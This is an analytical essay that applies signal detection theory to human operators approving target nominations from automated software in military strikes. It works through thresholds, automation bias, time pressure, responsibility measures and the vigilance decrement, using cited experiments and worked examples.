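Suppose software with a d′ of 2.5 scans 10,000 objects, of which 500 are valid targets. If its threshold lets through 1% of the invalid objects, its hit rate is Φ(2.5 − 2.33), or 57%. It nominates about 285 valid objects and 95 invalid ones. The table shows the results for stricter and laxer thresholds.

| Invalid objects nominated | Valid objects nominated | Nominations | π | Valid targets never nominated |
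|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | 148 | 94% | 361 |
| 1% | 57% | 380 | 75% | 216 |
| 5% | 80% | 877 | 46% | 98 |
| 10% | 89% | 1,394 | 32% | 56 |

A commander worried about missed launchers has a reason to move from the second row to the third, because this cuts the number of overlooked targets by more than half. But it also more than doubles the number of nominations and lowers π from 75% to 46%. Only 117 of the 497 extra nominations (24%) are valid.

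An operator who kept a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-approval rate of 0.30 would approve about 143 invalid nominations instead of 29, while valid approvals would rise only from 270 to 382. The operator should therefore become stricter. If a false approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best likelihood-ratio threshold rises from 1.0 to 3.5, while the time available for each nomination falls.

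In an experiment at the US Naval Research Laboratory, people did not save time by ignoring some of the extra alarms when alarms were more frequent. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students follow a moving box with a mouse while an alarm signalled when to check a second, hidden window. Four versions of the alarm had the same d′ of 2.32, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 15%. Students responded to about 97% of alarms, with no reliable difference between versions, so more alarms meant more checks. Each check took very little time, though, and operators whose inspections take longer might ignore some of the extra nominations.

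### Invalid nominations that look valid

The operator's false-approval rate will probably be higher than 0.30 for objects that have passed the software's filter. The 95 invalid objects that pass the 1% threshold are the highest-scoring of 9,500. The software has already removed the sheds and tractors, and what remains is more like the German truck that resembled a Scud launcher in See and colleagues' radar images. If the operator looks at the same picture, whatever misled the software may well mislead the operator too.

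The size of this effect depends on the correlation, ρ, between the software's score and the operator's impression among objects of the same true status. Suppose the operator would have a d′ of 2 on a random sample of the 10,000 objects. Invalid objects that pass the 1% threshold have software scores that average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean for all invalid objects. Valid objects that pass average only 0.69 standard deviations above their own mean, because more than half of them pass. The operator's curves for invalid and valid objects move up by ρ times these amounts, so the gap between them narrows by about 2ρ.

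With ρ at 0.5, the operator's d′ on actual nominations is about 1.1 instead of 2, after allowing for a slight narrowing of the curves. With ρ at 0.8, it is about 0.6. This happens even if the operator is not tired, rushed or too trusting. A test on a random mix of vehicles would overstate how well the same person performs on the objects the software sends them.

Relaxing the software's threshold to 5% makes the average invalid nomination a little easier to spot, and with ρ at 0.5 the operator's d′ rises from 1.1 to 1.2. An analyst who compared the periods before and after the change might conclude that the operator had improved.

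Some machine errors are easy for a person to catch. If the software nominates an empty field because of a fault in the radar return, an operator with a camera will see that nothing is there. For errors like this, ρ is close to zero or negative, and the operator's sensitivity falls little or not at all.

### A different criterion for each machine output

The software's output is evidence that the operator can take into account before looking at the object. Robinson and Sorkin described one way to do this in 1985, known as the contingent criterion model. In this model, the operator's sensitivity stays the same, but the criterion becomes more liberal after the machine outputs "target" and more conservative after "no target".

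The operator's best criterion after each machine output comes from the usual formula, with π replaced by the share of valid objects among those that receive that output. In the example with the 1% threshold, 75% of nominated objects and 2% of the others are valid. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the operator's d′ is 2, the best criterion is −0.55 after a nomination and +1.89 without one.

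*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the resulting hit rate of the person and machine together as a weighted average:

joint hit rate = H_m × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − H_m) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

H_m is the machine's hit rate, d′ is the operator's sensitivity, and c₊ and c₋ are the operator's criteria after a positive and a negative machine output. The joint false-alarm rate has the same form as the joint hit rate, with the machine's false-alarm rate in place of H_m and −d′/2 in place of d′/2. If the operator's impressions are independent of the machine's score, the joint d′ is about 2.9, compared with 2.5 for the machine alone and 2 for the operator alone.

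An operator who sees only nominations uses only c₊, and the second term disappears. In the example this reduces sensitivity only slightly, since the joint d′ is still about 2.8. The model becomes useful again when the software sorts its nominations by confidence. Suppose it labels the 380 nominations above the 1% threshold "high" and the next 497 "medium". If a false approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best criterion is 0 for the high group and +1.14 for the medium group. For an operator who ignores the labels, the best single criterion is +0.63, which is too strict for the high group and too lax for the medium group.

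### Ideal integration and shared imagery

The software could also display its score instead of a label. An ideal operator would then average the score with their own impression, giving each a weight proportional to its sensitivity. If the two sources are independent, the joint sensitivity is

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

which comes to 3.2 for an operator at 2 and software at 2.5. The exact weights hardly matter here, since equal weights would give almost the same figure.

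When the two sources are correlated, the formula becomes

d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)]

With ρ at 0.5, the joint d′ falls to 2.65. At 0.8 it is exactly 2.5, the same as for the software alone, because the score already contains everything in the operator's impression that bears on validity. If the software shows only the label "target", the operator can't see how far above the threshold the object scored, so inspecting it could still catch some errors. But displaying the score would achieve as much without an inspection.

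By contrast, an operator with a d′ of only 1 but independent evidence would raise the joint figure to 2.7. A mediocre view from a different sensor can therefore help more than a good look at the image the software has already used.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how well people combine their own judgement with a machine's. In three experiments, 113 adults in Australia decided whether images of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The dominant colour made up about 52% of each image. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, as participants were told in the instructions. Participants had a d′ of about 2 without the aid.

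The image stayed on screen until the person answered, and they received feedback after every trial. In the first and third experiments the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, while in the second it gave only the colour. Participants in the third experiment also earned points for accuracy.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven rules for combining the two judgements. The last column shows how far each rule's predicted d′ exceeded the d′ people achieved, averaged over the three experiments.

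| Rule | What the person does | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the two strengths of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages them with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts the criterion by the right amount after each output | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both judgements are "blue" | 0.46 |
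| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive of the two | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

(The serial filter is the mirror image of the no/no rule, because both detectors must say "yes".)

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average, but most would have done better by always copying its answer. They seem to have ignored the strength ratings, since the improvement was no larger in the experiments that provided them. The points made no clear difference either.

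Probability matching came closest to the observed sensitivity, but it predicted much larger shifts in criterion than people made. After the aid answered "orange" (the signal), the average criterion was −0.54, while the best criterion would have been −1.19. Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. People may have shifted their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, or they may have deferred to the aid in a random subset of the cases where they disagreed with it.

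In targeting, an operator who shifts the criterion too little would still overrule the software when the evidence against a target is strong, but one who defers at random would sometimes approve the target however strong that evidence is, which amounts to approving by default. Bartlett and McCarley favour the first explanation, because the second fits only if people's rates of deferring are spread evenly from never to always.

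Later work found similar shortfalls. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty with 127 participants. Performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The problem may be partly specific to machines. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did.

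These participants relied too little on a good machine, the opposite of automation bias. This doesn't show that operators reject too many nominations, because the dot task had no time pressure, both answers were equally common, and participants learned at once when they or the aid had been wrong. Operators approving targets usually have none of these advantages. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that people will simply follow a machine's advice.

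### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is taking no precautions when there is none. In targeting, an operator complies by approving what the software nominates, and relies on it by not searching among the objects it did not nominate.

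Loosening the software's threshold should affect compliance and reliance in opposite ways. When the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5% in the example, the share of nominations that are valid falls from 75% to 46%, so compliance should fall. The share of passed-over objects that are invalid rises from 97.8% to 98.9%, so reliance can rise. A log of approvals and rejections records only compliance. It doesn't show when an operator takes the lack of nominations in an area as proof that the area is empty.

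In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier experiments in which participants could check the machine's output against other information. The more often alarms were correct, the more often participants acted on them without checking. Participants also relied on the machine without checking more often when its non-alarms were more accurate.

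If better software leads the operator to approve more nominations unread, a larger share of the remaining invalid ones will get through, and some of the improvement will be lost. Approving nominations unread can be a sensible use of a busy operator's time, but it weakens the case for treating the operator as a constant second filter.

### How much the operator contributes

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a measure of how much the person adds to the joint outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. Let A be the final decision to attack or not, and M the machine's classification. The human share is

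S(A | M)/S(A)

where S(A) is the uncertainty about the decision and S(A | M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's output. The share is 0 if the output fully determines the decision and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that detects and classifies targets and needs a human's authorisation. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, has independent evidence, and values the outcomes as the machine's designers do. If the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, the human share is below 20%, and if it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. The operator has full authority to refuse, but their own evidence is almost never strong enough to justify overruling the machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can't guarantee that the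 human affects the outcome.

The share is higher if the operator and the designers disagree about the stakes. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the operator's likelihood-ratio threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. Engineers who set a lax threshold and rely on the operator to be strict therefore give the operator more to do, even if the machine is the better detector.

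People sometimes contribute more to a decision than they should under the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students identify defective factory items by the length of a rectangle, with a red or green light as the machine's advice. For students with a d′ of 1 and a machine with a d′ of 2.3, the model predicted a human share of 12%, but the measured share was 46%. Their combined d′ was 2.0, so the students' extra contribution made the results worse than the machine's alone.

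The results also change when the analysis covers only objects that the machine has already classified as targets, which are the ones an operator with a queue of nominations sees. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) estimates that the person's own information then contributes 80% to 100% for most combinations of sensitivities. The contribution is lower only when the operator's sensitivity is low and the machine's is high.

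More basically, the original measure captures how much the operator changes decisions, but not whether the changes are right. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, with the software's threshold at 1%, an operator with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-approval rate of 0.30 approves about 79% of nominations, and the human share is about 15%. Someone who approved 79% of nominations at random would also score 15%. Even a perfect operator would reach only 17%, because the software alone decides the outcome for the other 9,620 objects.

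## Less time per decision and the loss of sensitivity

The calculations so far used the same d′ for the operator at every request rate. But people discriminate better when they have longer to look, up to a limit, and a rising request rate leaves less time for each decision.

### The speed–accuracy function

Psychologists often describe the relation between time and sensitivity with a curve that climbs steeply at first and then levels off:

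d′(t) = λ[1 − exp(−r(t − δ))] when t > δ, and 0 before then

Here t is the time from the item's appearance to the response. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits the equation to the psychologist Wickelgren.

The asymptote, λ, is the d′ that the operator would reach with unlimited time. Blurred imagery or a convincing decoy would lower it. The intercept, δ, is the time that passes before the operator has any useful information, which for target approval would include opening the file and finding the object in the picture. The rate, r, determines how quickly sensitivity then rises towards λ. It reaches about 63% of λ at 1/r seconds after δ, as *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* notes. (That paper writes β for the rate, but here β is already the likelihood-ratio threshold.)

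To estimate the curve, experimenters often show participants an item, make them wait for a tone and then give them at most 300 milliseconds to respond. They vary the delay before the tone, calculate d′ for each delay and fit the curve to the results.

Another method is to vary how long the item stays visible. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, had 60 people look for knives in X-ray images of luggage shown for 0.25 to 3 seconds. A cue to the knife's location that was right 90% of the time raised the asymptote, λ, but did not shorten processing time, perhaps because people could double-check a smaller area. The benefit disappeared when the cue was right only 60% of the time. Even a reliable cue would add least to the d′ of the most rushed operators, who have time to reach only a small fraction of λ.

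### A worked case

Suppose that λ is 2.5, r is 0.05 per second and δ is 5 seconds. These values are illustrative. The operator keeps c at 0 and divides the hour equally among the nominations, 10% of which are invalid. The last three columns are hourly figures.

| Requests per hour | Seconds each | d′ | H | F | Valid targets approved | Wrong rejections | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
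| 30 | 120 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 24 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 180 | 20 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 121 | 41 | 4.6 |
| 360 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 197 | 127 | 14 |

When request volume rises by a factor of 12, false approvals rise by a factor of about 44. The volume alone accounts for the factor of 12, and the rise in the false-alarm rate F from 0.11 to 0.39 multiplies that by 3.7.

Halving the time per decision reduces sensitivity more when the operator already has little time. Cutting it from 120 seconds to 60 lowers d′ by only 0.15, while cutting it from 20 to 10 lowers d′ by 0.77. A headquarters that doubled the request rate once without trouble could therefore badly underestimate the effect of doubling it again.

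The average time per decision can also understate false approvals when nominations come in bursts. If the operator gets 30 nominations an hour but has 10 seconds for half of them and 230 seconds for the other half, the average is still 120 seconds. But false approvals would rise from 0.3 to about 0.7 an hour, because the extra time on the slow half adds almost nothing to d′.

The operator could hold false approvals at 0.3 an hour by becoming stricter as the rate rises. On these assumptions, they would approve 24 valid targets an hour at 30 requests an hour, 35 at 180 and 11 at 360, so an armed force would get fewer valid targets at the highest rate than at the lowest. The formula also leaves out any decline in performance over a long watch and the load of controlling several vehicles, both of which could lower d′ further.

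### Evidence accumulation and deadlines

The speed–accuracy function describes how sensitivity grows, but not how people decide when to stop looking. The dominant explanation is that they collect evidence until it reaches a boundary. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces this idea to statistical methods that Alan Turing and Abraham Wald independently developed for choosing between hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Stone turned these methods into a model of human choice in 1960.

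In the model, each moment of looking yields a small, noisy piece of evidence, and the observer keeps a running total. An operator would approve when the total reaches an upper boundary and reject when it reaches a lower one. The total drifts faster towards the correct boundary when the evidence is clearer. Moving the boundaries closer together makes decisions faster but less accurate, because the noise has less time to average out.

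Suppose that valid and invalid nominations are equally common. An operator who waits until the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of one answer will be wrong 5% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.3. If the operator settles for odds of 4 to 1 with equally clear evidence, the average decision takes less than a third as long, but the error rate rises to 20% and d′ falls to 1.7.

A d′ calculated from a log of decisions therefore reflects both how clear the evidence was and how much of it the operator waited for. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* calls the distance between the boundaries a measure of "response caution", which differs from a cautious criterion. Moving the boundaries closer together lowers d′, while moving both in the same direction, so that approval takes less evidence and rejection takes more, lowers c.

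According to *The samplr package*, the trade-off between speed and accuracy comes mainly from the distance between the decision boundaries, and less from the drift rate and the time spent on things other than deciding. If this holds for target approval, operators should regain much of the sensitivity they lose to haste as soon as they have more time.

With a hard deadline, time may run out before the total reaches either boundary. If a late answer earns nothing and a guess is right half the time, the best policy is to move the boundaries closer together during the decision so that they meet at the deadline. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, tested whether people do this. Ten young adults judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with only 16% of the dots moving together and a deadline of 0.8 or 1 second. Under that policy, their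 accuracy would have dropped to chance just before the deadline. It declined only slightly, and a model with fixed boundaries could explain the decline.

Other experiments have found that people do respond with less confidence as a deadline approaches, according to *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because slow answers can be less accurate even with fixed boundaries, since the drift rate varies from trial to trial (*Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*). Karşılar and colleagues suspect that decisions of about a second are too short for people to adjust along the way. If so, an inspection of 10 or 20 seconds might give different results.

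The operator's best response to a deadline depends on what happens to unanswered nominations. If they count as rejected, the operator doesn't need to guess and can require the same evidence for approval until time runs out. If the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects, any nomination the operator hasn't finished inspecting by the deadline is approved by default.

### What a rushed search leaves out

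*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) recorded how people search under time pressure. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images that were greyed out except for a small window, which they moved with a mouse. One group had 10 seconds per image and the other had 5. Sensitivity was 2.81 in the 10-second group and 1.96 in the 5-second group, measured as d_a, which allows the signal and noise distributions to have unequal variances. The 5-second group's miss rate was about 9 percentage points higher, and its false alarm rate was 4 points higher.

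The rushed group uncovered the images faster. When there was a weapon, they searched about as much of the image as the other group, but when there was none, they stopped after searching less of it. Their criterion was higher, at −0.05 compared with −0.24 for the other group, so they were less ready to report a weapon. Part of this shift may have arisen because the experiment counted a missing answer as "no weapon".

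Rieger and colleagues relate the pattern to a model in which people examine one item at a time and stop when they find a target. Ruling out a weapon requires looking everywhere, so a search that is cut short tends to end in "no weapon". By contrast, an operator who checks a nomination by looking for signs that it is wrong, such as children or a hospital marking, will probably approve it if the search is cut short, having found nothing wrong.

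In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They had no significant bias with time targets of 8 or 6 seconds, but at 4 and 2 seconds they leaned towards "same person". The only reliable difference in d′ was that it was lower at 4 seconds than at 6. Time pressure thus moved the criterion in opposite directions for faces and luggage, so it is unsafe to assume either direction for target approval.

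### Skipped inspections

Skipped inspections can also lower d′, as in the earlier example of an operator who approved half of the nominations by default. Heitz describes a rival to evidence accumulation, Ollman's "fast guess" model, in which people either guess at once or decide carefully. Under time pressure they simply guess more often. Yellott tested the model with an easy colour task and various deadlines. The estimated speeds of guesses and careful decisions hardly changed across deadlines, as the model predicts.

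Swensson then asked people which of two rectangles was longer, and sorted their responses into likely guesses and real decisions. People did mix the two, but in a harder version of the task, accuracy still varied with response time after Swensson excluded the likely guesses. Later work has found that errors are slower than correct answers in some tasks and faster in others, while guessing models can produce only one pattern or the other. Heitz concludes that guessing can't be the sole explanation for the speed-accuracy trade-off, although people can choose to guess.

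In target approval, approving by default plays the part of the fast guess. If the operator approves a share g of nominations unseen and inspects the rest with rates H₀ and F₀, the overall rates are

H = g + (1 − g)H₀

F = g + (1 − g)F₀

In the earlier example, with F₀ at 0.30, skipping half of the inspections lowered measured d′ by about 0.6. The loss is larger for an operator who inspects more accurately. With F₀ at 0.10 and H₀ still at 0.95, skipping half of the inspections lowers d′ from 2.9 to 1.8 and c from −0.2 to −1.0. This operator then approves an average of 5.5 out of every 10 invalid nominations, instead of 1.

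Response times could help an analyst distinguish skipped inspections from hurried ones. Operators who approve by default, without inspecting the target, should produce a cluster of very fast approvals and hardly any equally fast rejections. Hurried inspection should make both approvals and rejections faster. The distinction matters because extra time would help an operator who is hurrying but might not help one who has stopped inspecting targets.

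Skipping some inspections can lead to fewer false approvals than hurrying all of them, as long as uninspected nominations are left unapproved. In the worked case, at 180 requests an hour, an operator who spends 20 seconds on each nomination makes 4.6 false approvals an hour. Spending 120 seconds on each of 30 nominations and approving the other 150 unseen raises that number to 15. Leaving those 150 unapproved lowers it to 0.3, but the operator then approves only 24 valid targets an hour, compared with 121 at 20 seconds each.

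### Following the machine when time is short

People with less time to inspect a target themselves may rely more on the machine. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended more on the aid. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

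Rice and Keller reported a similar finding in another paper the same year. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure followed it more and did at least as well as the aid.

A simple calculation shows how haste can improve results. Suppose that the person is right with probability P and the aid with probability A, and that the person adopts the aid's answer in a share q of their disagreements, regardless of which of them is right. The final answer is then correct with probability

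qA + (1 − q)P

Say that time pressure lowers P from 85% to 70% and raises q from 0.3 to 0.8. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, joint accuracy rises from 88% to 90%, even though the person has become much worse at the task. With an aid that is right 65% of the time, it falls from 79% to 66%. The contribution of the extra deference is the change in q multiplied by A − P, where P is the rushed person's accuracy. It adds 12.5 points with the good aid and subtracts 2.5 with the poor one. (The rest of the fall with the poor aid comes from the person's own decline.)

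By this reasoning, deference should help most when the task is hard and P is low. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) varied both the difficulty of the search and the time available. They found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find than when they were hard to find.

The habit of deferring may outlast the time pressure. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who did the first session under time pressure kept following the aid in the second, even if they then had more time to overrule it. This helped them because the aid was equally accurate in both sessions. An operator who learned the same habit during a busy week might keep it after the software had become less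 accurate.

Experiments with luggage X-rays have not reproduced the benefit. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. When the aid gave its advice before they inspected the image, time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure harmed only people without the aid. It never improved the results, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have. A nominated target normally reaches the operator with the software's judgement already attached, as in the experiment where the aid gave no protection against time pressure.

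Rieger and colleagues also tested an aid in their moving-window experiment. It was right 85% of the time, and they found no sign that people depended on it more when rushed. They note that the studies by Rice and co-workers used much stronger time pressure. Participants in the moving-window experiment also had little reason to defer to the aid, because they were right more often without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

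A larger experiment found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, but it found no clear increase in the errors they accepted. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their own. They changed it on 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds, partly because their first answers were worse under time pressure and so disagreed with the system more often.

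Participants' final accuracy was between 78% and 80% at all three durations, well below the system's. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy from that of their first answers by 44% at 2 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was weak because the system made only two errors at each duration. Hua and colleagues also describe an experiment with medical X-rays in which a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, but people who were both rushed and aided searched less of each image.

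Professionals may be more resistant to bad advice than students or online volunteers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from an AI. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side after they saw an incorrect prediction.

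This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread of errors, the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that the experts gave the AI more weight when they had less time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

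A decision to approve or reject has no exact counterpart to a larger error in estimating a percentage, because a false approval is the same decision however confident the operator was. Giving more weight to the machine's output would matter only when it changed the decision. Rosbach and colleagues also caution that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, which is also true of operators working through a queue of nominations.

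Military studies add a little evidence. *Effects of Time Pressure* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) found that people planning simulated strikes used their automated tool more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) tested the effect of stress, without time limits, on 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, most of them serving members of the military. Stress raised their cortisol levels but not their overall reliance on an AI adviser. They took longer to overrule the adviser than to follow it, which suggests that people may overrule it less often when time is short.

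Deference may not help with a queue of nominations as it did in these experiments. In the luggage and face tasks, the machine could answer yes or no, so following its answer separated the two kinds of case. An operator who sees only nominations always gets the answer "valid", so following the machine means approving everything. H and F are then both 1, and accuracy equals π, however good the software was at choosing what to nominate.

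A hurried inspection is better than approving everything only if K, the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a wrong rejection, is high enough. In the worked case, with c at 0, K has to be above about 1.1 if each inspection takes 120 seconds, 3.1 if it takes 20 seconds, and 5.8 if it takes 10 seconds. If K is 50, 10-second inspections are much better than approving everything, but their expected loss is still about 230 per 100 nominations, compared with 90 for rejecting everything unread.

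## Frequent nominations and sustained attention

The speed–accuracy function does not account for how long a person has been on shift. People who watch for rare events usually detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* traces the study of this pattern to the Second World War, when British radar observers flying over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they kept watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a clock whose hand occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Detections of these jumps fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

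The event rate is the number of items per minute that the observer has to inspect, whether or not they are critical. For an operator approving targets, it is the request rate. People detect fewer critical events when the event rate is high, and their performance tends to decline more steeply over time. This happens even when critical events remain the same share of all events. A higher request rate might therefore do harm both by leaving less time for each nomination and by wearing the operator down faster.

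Vigilance researchers call the rare critical event the "signal". If most nominations are valid, the signal is an invalid nomination, as in the oversight studies that treat the machine's error as the signal. This reverses the terms, so a false alarm means rejecting a valid nomination, and an observer who becomes more conservative corresponds to an operator who becomes more willing to approve.

### Lost sensitivity or a shifting criterion

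Suppose the operator from the first example starts a shift with H = 0.95 and F = 0.30. If d′ falls by a fifth during the shift, F rises to 0.38 and H drops to 0.92. If c falls by 0.2 instead, F rises to 0.37 and H also rises, to 0.97. The operator approves about as many invalid targets in either case, but wrongly rejects more valid ones after the loss of sensitivity and fewer after the shift in criterion.

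The first researchers to apply detection theory to vigilance got different results. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found only a shift in criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in d′, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field. Two years later, Mackworth found that the result could depend on the event rate. When people watched for an occasional brighter flash, d′ fell if the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not if they came slowly.

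Parasuraman and Davies sorted the published experiments in 1977 and found that sensitivity declined only when events came 24 or more times a minute and observers also had to compare each item with a remembered standard. Researchers call a task that requires this comparison from memory a successive task. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once.

Parasuraman (1979) tested the idea in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*. Participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task, the sounds were bursts of noise, and participants listened for a tone hidden in some of them. In the successive task, the sounds were tones, and participants listened for one that was slightly louder than usual. They rated their confidence after every sound, so Parasuraman could estimate sensitivity from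 a whole ROC curve.

Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate. But detections and false alarms both fell in all four groups, which Klein and Feltmate attribute to a criterion shift. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only in the successive task.

Klein and Feltmate are not sure that memory is the reason. The ordinary tones in the successive task closely resembled the louder ones, and people may respond less to a stimulus after many near-copies of it. A reference picture on the screen should help an operator if the problem is memory. But if the problem is repetition, an operator who has just seen 50 similar trucks might become worse at noticing the one that is different, even with the picture.

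### The 1995 meta-analysis

In *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance*, See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) later found losses of sensitivity in many more kinds of task. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity declined in the vast majority of conditions.

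They also distinguished sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters or numbers. The table shows how the predicted loss of sensitivity changed as the event rate rose from 5 to 60 a minute.

| | Sensory | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous** | Shrank modestly | Grew from near 0 to about 0.5 |
| **Successive** | Grew from near 0 to about 1.0 | Shrank modestly |

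A slow event rate is not always safe, because in two of the four kinds of task the predicted loss was largest at the slowest rates.

Target approval can involve more than one type of task. Recognising a launcher from memory in a grainy image resembles a successive sensory task, where event rate has the largest effect. Checking coordinates against a list of protected sites is closer to a simultaneous cognitive task, where the effect is about half as large. Many operators would do both for the same nomination.

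### Why performance declines

According to the resource account, vigilance is hard work because each inspection draws on a limited mental capacity that the observer can't fully restore during the watch. Less is therefore left for later items, and a higher event rate presumably uses up the capacity faster. People rate vigilance tasks as a substantial burden on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Grier et al. (2003) contrast the resource account with the older view that these tasks demand so little that observers become under-aroused.

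Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe a rival account in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, in which capacity stays constant but observers let more of it drift towards unrelated thoughts. Attention can also lapse completely, for instance during a distraction or a microsleep, so the observer responds without regard to the item.

These accounts explain lost sensitivity better than they explain a shift in criterion. A more natural explanation for the shift is that observers begin by expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true frequency. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation.

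*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes a "vicious circle" that could take the adjustment too far. Observers who become more conservative miss weak signals, conclude that signals are even rarer than they thought, and become more conservative still. Similarly, an operator who catches fewer invalid nominations might take this as evidence that the software is reliable and approve even more readily.

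Mackworth's early experiments are some evidence against the idea that the vigilance decrement comes simply from draining a reserve of attention. A half-hour break could reduce or eliminate the decrement, but so could a telephone call, which seems too short to restore much capacity. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation covers all cases and that several causes often operate together.

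Operators might also keep performing well for a while as they become more strained. The dynamic adaptability theory of stress, which Szalma and Teo (2012) tested, predicts that rising demands increase people's stress and perceived workload before their performance fails. If so, operators' complaints about strain would be a better early warning than their error rates.

### The dispute over false alarms

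*A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) argues that analysts can mistake a growing reluctance to report signals for a loss of sensitivity. This reluctance should reduce both detections and false alarms, but observers in these tasks raise so few false alarms that the rate has almost no room to fall. The analyst therefore sees only the drop in detections.

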